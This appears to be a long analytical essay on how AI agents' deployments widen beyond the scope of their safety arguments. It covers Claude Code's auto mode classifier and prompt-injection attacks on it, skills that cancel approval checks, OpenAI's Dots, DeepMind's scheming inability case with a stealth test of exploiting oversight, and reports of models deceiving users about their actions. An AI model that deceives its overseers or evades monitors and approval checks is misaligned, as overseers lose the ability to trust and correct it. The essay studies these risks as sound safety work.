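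Other people's instructions can loosen the checks too. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for an agent, which users can get from an online marketplace. Baumann and colleagues found that 28% of Claude Code sessions used at least one. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes checks enforced by the software around an agent from checks that exist only because an instruction asks for them. A skill can cancel an instructed check and can guide the agent around an enforced one. Users who add a skill to give the agent a new ability may not realise that it also stops the agent from asking them something it would otherwise have asked.

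### Auto mode

Auto mode, Anthropic's response to approval fatigue, hands many approvals to a classifier, which is itself an AI model. Anthropic designed it to allow reading, searching and edits inside the project folder without a check, and users can review and reverse the edits later. The classifier examines most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they happen. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those blocks. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse can't influence the result. A separate filter looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material the agent reads.

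In Anthropic's first published tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

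Whether Claude Code's auto mode makes people safer depends on what they were doing before. Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action. It began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode to Prevent Mass File Deletions* (2026). The OECD's AI incident monitor treated it as a safety improvement in *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026), which was reasonable while auto mode was opt-in.

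On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. This extended it to people who had never asked for it, including some who read their approval prompts. Anthropic published new evidence for the change. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work.

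Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection 720 times against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode and never succeeded. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models with the permission checks off, so auto mode itself explains little of the result. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. It also used its own browser connection and did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension, so the result does not show how often attacks would succeed against Claude's browser agent as customers use it.

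The programmer Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes another outside test, in which auto mode's classifier missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Ambiguous requests are the hardest kind, so the 81% figure isn't an error rate for everyday work. Many of the misses were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier.

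The average user is probably safer in auto mode than clicking through prompts, but an organisation's safety argument may have depended on those prompts. Hightower (2026), who writes a newsletter for software engineers, pointed out that a written control under which the developer approves each action stopped applying on the day the default changed. The organisation might replace it with a better control, but someone has to know that the old one no longer applies. Anthropic announced the change a week ahead and at first left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, to give administrators time to review it.

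In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its Claude apps on the same plans. The company said it had used its earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the data in its announcement were specifically for Claude Code. Some of the reasoning behind auto mode is also specific to coding. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files freely because programmers can restore old versions, but they can't undo a message the agent has already sent that way.

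### Dots

Dots are OpenAI's personal agents inside ChatGPT. Each has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". That description is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a new use, but changes in who has a Dot and what it can reach are easier to track.

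OpenAI launched Dots a day after abandoning a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Sam Altman, the chief executive, didn't discuss the abandoned model on stage (Huamani, *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*, 2026). Elsewhere that day, he and other executives assured users that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better aligned (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). OpenAI's safety page, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), describes a protected workspace for each Dot, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a Dot acts.

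OpenAI first offered Dots on personal accounts only to Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* that by 20 November OpenAI was testing them on the $20 Plus plan. On 2 December it opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are now available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise.

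| Date in 2026 | Change | What the company offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| March | Auto mode preview for Claude Code Team customers | Tests of the classifier on real and simulated actions |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team | Study with 1,053 testers, real sessions and outside attacks |
| Late October | The default extends to most Claude apps on those plans | Findings from Claude Code, with changes across all products |
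| 29 September | Dots open to Pro subscribers | Safety page and assurances about GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Some Plus subscribers test Dots, and cheaper models take over some tasks | Gains in efficiency |
| 2 December | Dots open to all Plus subscribers | Work with Pro users on reliability, and further gains in efficiency |

The reasons OpenAI gave reporters for the December expansion were mostly about whether Dots worked well and cost little enough to run. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had spent the months since launch improving Dots with Pro users, whom it described as "eager early adopters". It had also begun sending some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. These models may be just as safe, but the September assurance was about a particular model, which no longer handled every task by December.

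Experience with Pro users is useful evidence, but it may not carry over to everyone on a cheaper plan. In Anthropic's June report, when coding sessions ran into trouble, the people Anthropic rated as novices gave up without any code to show for it 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Early adopters of Dots may likewise be better than average at noticing when an agent has gone wrong and correcting it.

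Dots can also connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the launch post, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). By December a Dot could, with the user's permission, fill in saved passwords, and in the US it could check out at online shops (Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The user still approves every purchase. People may well check a purchase more carefully than a shell command that comes after dozens of others, though Anthropic's results suggest that how carefully they check depends on how often the agent requests approval.

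OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy a Dot into an email thread to schedule a meeting. Everyone else on the thread could then send text to the agent, including people who have never used ChatGPT and don't know which of the user's accounts it can open.

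## How precisely do safety arguments for AI state their context?

Giving a personal agent its own email address takes it outside its safety argument only if someone wrote down which uses the argument covers. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety argument for one of its models, and outside reviewers later checked it step by step. Their review is a good test of how precisely a leading developer describes the context it assumes.

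### DeepMind's argument

The argument, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, is about the danger that Gemini 2.5 Pro might scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. It is hard to prove that a model has no such goals, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm even if it had them. Researchers call this an inability argument.

DeepMind's first premise is that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment, and stealth is the ability to get round oversight. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities at the required level. If both premises hold, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

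The high bar for stealth comes from an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those people.

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one test of each kind. In the stealth test, the model plays a customer-support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations. To get a top score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In the situational awareness test, the model has to write something long, but a setting limits how much it can write at a time. It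 succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings. DeepMind concluded from the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming in "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company.

### The outside review

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and colleagues describe a review that took them about four person-months. The six reviewers each worked roughly one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then examined its scope, logic and evidence together.

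They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped create. It requires reviewers to look for defeaters, which are doubts that, if justified, would undermine a claim or the reasoning behind it. Whoever writes the safety case has to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

One defeater is that a model with excellent stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because somebody might put the relevant information in its prompt. The reviewers also suggested the reverse, that a model that understood its situation but was bad at hiding might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If both doubts are justified, either ability could be enough for severe harm, so DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both.

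The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had left those ten open without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write safety cases tend to look for reasons why a system is safe. The reviewers' paper therefore lists gaps in the argument, and it isn't evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro has ever schemed.

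### "AI model X in deployment Y"

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument is that "AI model X in deployment Y" is incapable of severe harm, whether or not the model is misaligned. X stands for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers found that DeepMind had never properly filled in Y. Sorted by the five parts of a deployment context, these were the gaps:

| Part of the context | What DeepMind specified | What the reviewers couldn't tell |
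|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | People inside the company | Which teams, and whether the rest of Google counts |
| What it can read | Nothing definite | Whether it has memory, internet access or access to internal systems |
| What it can do | Nothing definite | Which tools it has, and how far it can act alone |
| Who checks it | "Default oversight", comparable to that of employees | Who reviews its work, how fast they can step in and who can shut it down |
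| What others rely on it for | AI research and safety work, by implication | Which tasks, and whether products such as Search or Android depend on them |

Even the word "model" is ambiguous. It might mean only the language model, or it might include the tools, the long-term memory and the scaffold (the software that runs the model step by step and passes it the results). The reviewers wrote their own description of a typical internal system, with eleven components, and said that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model.

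This criticism seems a little unfair. By the reviewers' own account, the awareness tests mostly involved an agent working on a Linux computer with access to its configuration files, so the model must have had some software around it. Their stronger complaint is that DeepMind didn't show that this test setup resembles what employees use. Most of the awareness tests also lasted only one session, whereas an agent with memory can gather facts about its surroundings over many sessions.

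It is also unclear whether "internal" means Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The reviewers thought the stakes were high either way, but an agent that helps a research team with experiments needs a different safety argument from one that changes Chrome's code.

This vagueness also makes function creep harder to notice. The reviewers describe how a team might start by using a model for code review and testing, come to trust it, and check it less and less until it writes most of the team's new software. They consider this scenario highly plausible where controls are weak, though they had no evidence that it had happened at Google. Every stage would count as "internal deployment", so the team could go from the first to the last without doing anything that the safety case, as written, excludes.

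DeepMind expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months. This loose time limit is better than none, but the reviewers point out that DeepMind didn't tie the period to anything measurable.

The reviewers also point out that the safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind is working to improve. A model that understands its situation can do more work without help. Planning and creativity are useful in a product, but they also help a model find ways to act that nobody is monitoring. A model that can tell what other people know and believe is better at both conversation and deception. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, and to specify the deployment contexts, as well as the model versions, for which it is valid.

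### Why inability depends less on context

An argument that relies on safeguards can fail as soon as somebody removes one. The original safety argument for the office agent failed once most of the people checking its drafts no longer worked in finance. An inability argument holds up better when the context changes. A model that lacks the skill to deceive its overseers won't gain it just because 380 more people can use the model or someone has turned off the approval prompts.

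But it matters why the agent can't do something. The office agent couldn't leak staff email at first because it couldn't read any, and this protection disappeared when an administrator gave the agent access. DeepMind's claim is about the model's own skill, which an administrator can't change with a setting.

Still, an agent's surroundings can make up for some of what the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in the prompt, a retrieved document or notes from an earlier session. It may not need much skill at hiding if the scaffold lets it string together many small actions, such as reading a file and changing a setting, that don't look suspicious individually. Both abilities can also matter less if the agent's account has far too many privileges. The reviewers identified these routes by reasoning and didn't demonstrate them with Gemini. The routes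 are still a problem for DeepMind's first premise, which sets the level of ability a model would need without specifying how much help it might get.

The bar for stealth depends on context even more directly, because it makes sense only if the company watches the model at least as closely as it watches its employees. DeepMind acknowledged that economic pressure might lead to weaker oversight. The reviewers suggested limiting the claim to an environment with specified checks and treating the safety case as inapplicable where those checks are missing. They also noted that the argument relies so heavily on human oversight that it may not be a pure inability argument.

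DeepMind also relied on the premise that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers replied with two accidents, neither of which required any skill at hiding. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

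CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's diagram makes a broad claim about any severe harm by a misaligned model, while its text makes a narrower claim about scheming. Both incidents were accidents, so they are stronger evidence against the broad claim. But users and regulators would presumably care about the harm whether or not the model had schemed.

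Inability is also hard to establish. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally specify what a system will do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. In practice, "the model can't do this" means that it didn't do it in the tests. According to Barrett and colleagues, nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the eleven amount to about three different tests. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacks the behaviour tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use.

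A developer can rely less on such tests by adding other grounds for confidence. Anthropic (2025), for example, claimed both that its model was weak at complex deception and that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals.

### Research paper or grounds for release?

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. Google's model card cites the case. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

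The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was only research, criticising it for lacking a hazard log and numerical risk targets is harsh. Its unclear scope is a problem either way, because somebody can later apply the conclusion to a use the authors never examined.

Google did something similar in November 2025, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro for public release. To its credit, it reran the tests instead of relying on the old results. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google had tested a similar earlier version, but judged that the final one was not materially more capable.

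However, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind had originally made that argument about a model used inside the company, and Google was now using it to play down a warning about a model for the public.

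Google's reasoning may still be right, since a model that really lacks a skill should also lack it when used outside the company. But customers can connect the model to tools and data that Google didn't choose, and these might supply some of what the model lacks. The reviewers note that DeepMind's paper suggested extending the analysis to "real deployment" without considering how internal and external use differ.

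Barrett and colleagues also found DeepMind's argument clearly presented and its tests thoughtful. They commended the decision to publish the tests and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. A vaguer document would have given them less to criticise. DeepMind had clarified its top-level claim for them at the start, and they gave it the chance to comment on a draft.

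The next version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review. Stealth and situational awareness, previously only exploratory, now have their own "tracked capability level". A model reaches it if Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. For stealth, the definition refers to getting round basic oversight, a lower bar than the "top human-level" ability in the 2025 safety case.

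Google considers a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because it should then lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This inability argument applies regardless of the deployment. Once a model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness, Google periodically assesses its risks, including in "high-risk internal deployments", and can take the safeguards and scale of use into account. Google therefore considers context mostly after the inability argument has failed.

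Google addresses part of the reviewers' objection to testing the model alone. It now aims to test models with the kinds of scaffolding and other additions that people are likely to use. It also reassesses a later version if new capabilities could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. But this rule applies only to new versions, so giving an unchanged model more tools wouldn't trigger it.

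Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections for the scope and the key assumptions of its loss-of-control risk assessment. Barrett and colleagues had asked developers to state both.

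## Why can each small expansion pass review while the total risk grows?

Suppose the company with the office agent is stricter than Google and reviews every expansion before it happens, including new tools for an unchanged model. It could still end up with far more risk than the head of finance accepted, even if all the reviewers are careful.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk assessment requires someone to list the full scope of an activity in advance, which isn't practical for a general-purpose agent. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits the assessment. Reviewers then approve this narrow version and assess any later expansion separately.

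### The moving baseline

A reviewer who receives a request to widen an agent's role will naturally ask how much riskier the agent would become than it is now. Suppose reviewers accept any change that raises the risk by no more than 10%, and that at the start ten wrong payments a year slip past the people checking. If each change raises the risk by the full 10%, the figure is 11 after the first change and about 31 (10 × 1.1¹²) after the twelfth, though the last reviewer approved a rise of only about three.

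Real changes would raise the risk by different amounts, and some would lower it. But the choice of baseline matters. If the company had also capped the risk at 1.5 times the original level, reviewers would have rejected the fifth change.

One possible safeguard is to require every version to be no worse than the last. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists variants of this principle in transport safety and in the US Food and Drug Administration's test of "substantial equivalence". The requirement would stop the drift if reviewers could measure risk exactly. But if the agent gets 1% of its drafts wrong, they would need well over 100,000 drafts from each version to reliably detect a rise to 1.1%. A trial on a few hundred invoices would usually show no significant difference, and 12 such trials in a row could give the same result.

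Dutta and Moharir call this kind of growth "authority drift". It is hard to track because an agent's powers depend on its prompts, tool settings, access rights and approval rules, which are usually kept in different places. Their inventory puts all of these into one versioned record, and a tool flags risky differences between versions. This works well if the company compares each new version with the one its safety argument covered. If it compares each version only with the previous one, the baseline still moves with every change, and the tool can miss the growth in total risk.

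### Permissions that interact

Reviewers can judge every permission correctly and still miss a dangerous combination. Neither permission to add a supplier nor permission to pay one is alarming by itself, but a person with both can invent a supplier and pay it. Finance departments have long kept the two permissions separate for this reason.

An agent with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of permissions. Going from one permission to 12, one at a time, takes 11 reviews and creates 66 pairs. If reviewers consider only the new permission each time, they examine none of those pairs.

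Most of the 66 pairs of permissions will be harmless, and checking them is manageable. A reviewer who compared each new permission with all the existing ones would check six pairs on average, and 11 at the last review. But an administrator who gets a request for calendar access has no particular reason to think about the payment tool. Checking pairs also isn't always enough, because some of the best-known dangerous combinations involve three permissions, and 12 permissions form 220 groups of three.

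Permissions also interact with the rest of the deployment. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that once a product connects input channels, tools, sessions and permissions, its configuration can account for much of the risk. The office agent's web form for suppliers adds no permission, so a count of pairs of permissions would miss it. Yet the form affects every permission the agent already has, because suppliers can now try to make the agent use them.

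### Success read as proof

Suppose the office agent sometimes confuses two suppliers with similar names. The finance staff are alarmed when they first catch the mistake. They catch it again the next month, and after a while everyone regards it as a quirk. By the time somebody proposes dropping approval for small payments, the agent has been confusing the names for months without causing any losses.

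The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, failed.

NASA had known for years that gas was eroding the O-rings, which were not designed to erode. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan describes how engineers tested the joint after the first erosion, thought they understood the cause and accepted the damage. The next launches went well, and then the O-rings eroded again. Each time, a second O-ring behind the first kept the gas in.

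In July 1985, engineers found that a second O-ring had also eroded, which meant the first had failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the manager of the booster project placed a formal constraint on later launches and then regularly waived it.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this didn't seem reckless at the time. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage happened in such odd circumstances that nobody expected it to recur. Other damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA's launch review had four levels and was deliberately adversarial, but the upper levels depended on the project groups for evidence, so they approved each decision to accept the damage. NASA did stop flights for problems it considered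 clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

Richard Feynman described the same pattern in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. The review criteria often became gradually less strict, and people accepted a risk because the shuttle had flown with it before. He compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam. The bridge is still standing, but the crack shows that the design has failed, so the remaining two thirds of the beam is not a safety margin.

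The office agent's record has the same flaw. The agent has made mistakes for months without causing losses, which shows that the finance staff are good at catching them. This is a reason to keep the staff's checks, but the proposal uses it as a reason to drop them.

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident came from "mistake, not misconduct", and critics attack this part of her account most. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) objects that her conclusion excuses the people who made the decision to launch. On the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, unanimously opposed launching in the cold, and four managers overruled them. Nobody had told the astronauts about the O-rings. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' opposition.

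Allinson is right that overruling unanimous experts isn't a routine mistake. The objection is weaker for the earlier years, when engineers themselves kept accepting the erosion. After Challenger, the managers the commission had faulted were transferred or retired early. NASA then lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting damage from falling foam, which suggests the problem didn't depend on those particular managers.

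Still, the two accounts suggest different remedies. A record of what people at the company originally expected would help if they have stopped noticing that the agent confuses suppliers, but not if a clerk has noticed and the manager wants the savings anyway. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, complain that safety research often neglects this second problem. They quote the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warns that explaining disasters by "culture" obscures conflicts of interest and tends to put responsibility on low-level workers.

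### Split responsibility

The people who change the office agent may work for different organisations. The vendor might change a default so that the agent asks for approval less often. The company operating the agent might connect it to email. An employee tired of confirming the same monthly invoice might tell it to stop asking about that supplier.

The vendor, the administrator and the employee can each have sensible reasons for thinking that somebody else has checked the remaining risks. The vendor expects its customers to set their own approval rules. The administrator assumes that the vendor has tested the agent with email, and the employee assumes that the administrator would have blocked anything dangerous. Nobody has all the information needed to check whether the original safety argument still holds. The vendor has the evidence about the model, the company knows which systems it has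 connected, and only the employee knows how carefully anyone reads the drafts.

This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Vaughan calls it "structural secrecy" when an organisation's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though they all know it exists. NASA made this worse by cutting its own safety staff and shifting oversight to contractors. Some FAA staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but the key certification engineers did not.

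AI agents also take over some of the reviewing. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes a software change that a person requests, a model writes, an automated system tests and another person approves. A colleague who approves a change can be questioned about it later and punished for negligence, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided in advance who answers for it.

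The problem extends to other companies' agents. If a supplier uses its own agent to fill in the web form, two agents that nobody has tested together will be negotiating about payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that commercial sensitivities can make it hard for companies to coordinate such tests.

### Gradual rollout as a safety method

A strong objection to this argument is that careful engineers make systems safe by taking small steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends moving from simulations to a restricted pilot and only then to full use, so that failures appear while the damage is small and reversible. Giving all 400 of the company's employees the final version on the first day would have been much worse.

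Strigini (2025), a software reliability researcher, gives an example of how informative early experience can be. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in a hundred chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the certifiers were badly wrong. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the chance that the model is one of the bad ones falls from 10% to about five in a million, because a bad one would almost certainly have had an accident by then.

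Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly this kind of experience would justify expanding a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Suppose there was a 92% chance at the start that the vehicles had no dangerous fault. Any amount of driving without a mishap then gives 95% confidence that the next five times as much driving will also be free of mishaps. For a fleet of constant size, a year without a mishap gives that confidence for the next five years. If the fleet grows steadily from zero, the first year gives it for only about the next 17 months, because the larger fleet does the same amount of driving in less time.

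For the office agent, six months without an incident among 20 users would support another 600 user-months of use, which 400 users would reach in six weeks. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes a 92% chance that the agent has no dangerous fault, and few people would put the chance that high for a language model.

### The rule of three

A simpler calculation needs no starting estimate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* independent uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet had a disaster with a procedure.

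A thousand uses without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%, which still allows some 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but a thousand uses are too few to show that.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before the Challenger accident. For so few flights, the exact formula is more accurate than the shortcut, and it gives an upper limit of about 12% on the risk of disaster per flight. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The 24 successful flights were consistent with both estimates, so they could not settle the disagreement, and the damaged O-rings were much more informative about the risk.

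The rule also requires the uses to be independent. If the office agent handles 50 near-identical invoices from each of 20 suppliers, the company has learned much less than it would from 1,000 independent uses. The company also can't keep checking the results and expand as soon as they look good, because each check is another chance for them to look good by luck. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns against using ordinary confidence intervals for repeated checks and recommends statistical methods designed for them.

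Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, even if it hadn't produced one so far, and then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is far more informative than the rule of three, but the method assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones and that attackers don't adapt.

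### When the next stage is different

Function creep breaks the assumption of a fixed context. Bishop and colleagues say their model is certain to hold only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. They warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much old evidence is worth after such a change. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones, though the exact number depends on their assumptions. The car was moving to conditions that were probably easier, whereas the office agent went from specialists to everybody and then to outsiders, so the company would struggle to argue that its new context was no worse.

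A staged rollout is still very good at finding frequent, visible faults. If the agent misreads one invoice in a hundred, there is a 95% chance that it will misread at least one in 300. The company can then fix the fault or go back a stage, if somebody notices. A misread total will probably lead to a complaint, but a leaked email may not, and the company would then count the leak as a successful use. Pilots can also look safer than full use because people supervise them more closely, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* points out.

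Rare, severe harm is much harder to find this way. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment in 100,000 goes to a fraudster, the company would need about 300,000 payments with no fraud. At 1,000 payments a month, that would take about 25 years.

A rollout also provides little evidence of how an agent will handle future attackers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing agents against deliberate attacks before releasing them to a small share of real users, which is sensible because the early users may include no attackers. A thief has little reason to study an agent that only drafts entries for 20 finance staff. Once the agent answers suppliers and makes payments, it becomes a much better target, and its clean record from the drafting stage is almost no help in predicting how it will respond to an attack.

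## What fails when more people gain access?

When only 20 finance staff could use the office agent, an attacker could reach it only by being one of them or tricking one of them. The head of finance didn't mention this in the email, because people rarely think to write down that they trust their colleagues not to steal.

A safety argument made for a small audience usually assumes that the organisation knows who the users are, that they mean no harm and understand the system's weaknesses, and that somebody would notice if one of them misused it. These assumptions were reasonable for the finance staff, who sat in one department and knew that the agent sometimes confused suppliers with similar names. They are much less reasonable for a supplier using the web form. The company can't be sure who is typing, the supplier has never heard of the problem with names, and no colleague is there to notice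 an odd request.

### The chance of one dangerous user

Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a system to do serious harm. The chance that a group of *n* users includes at least one such person is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

| Users | Chance of at least one dangerous user | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 50,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

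The rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one and it would depend on the kind of harm. But the pattern is the same for any small rate. An organisation that assumes all its users are harmless will probably be right if it has 500 users and almost certainly wrong if it has a million, even if the average user is no worse.

The formula also assumes that each user has the same chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. If dangerous users instead arrive in groups of five, because one recruits the rest, and the overall rate stays the same, the chance of having any among 50,000 users falls to about 10%, but an organisation that has one will have five. Self-selection is a bigger problem. If people who want to do harm seek out a system with weak safeguards, the rate among its users might be one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one among 50,000 rises above 99%.

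Vetting lowers the proportion of dangerous users, but it must be very effective to offset a large increase in users. To keep the risk among 50,000 people as low as it was among 500 unvetted ones, vetting would have to screen out 99% of the dangerous ones. A check of qualifications alone might fall far short of that. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

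These figures are the chance that the assumption of harmless users is false. The chance of harm is lower, because a dangerous user still has to attempt it and succeed.

### Fifty thousand contractors

Anthropic made a mistake involving an audience of about this size. Like other developers, it pays people to talk to its models and judge the answers, and it trains on their feedback. Most of these people work for outside vendors. In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers on its more capable models to block content that would help someone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms used to collect this feedback.

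The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Roughly 50,000 people had access with the filters off and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

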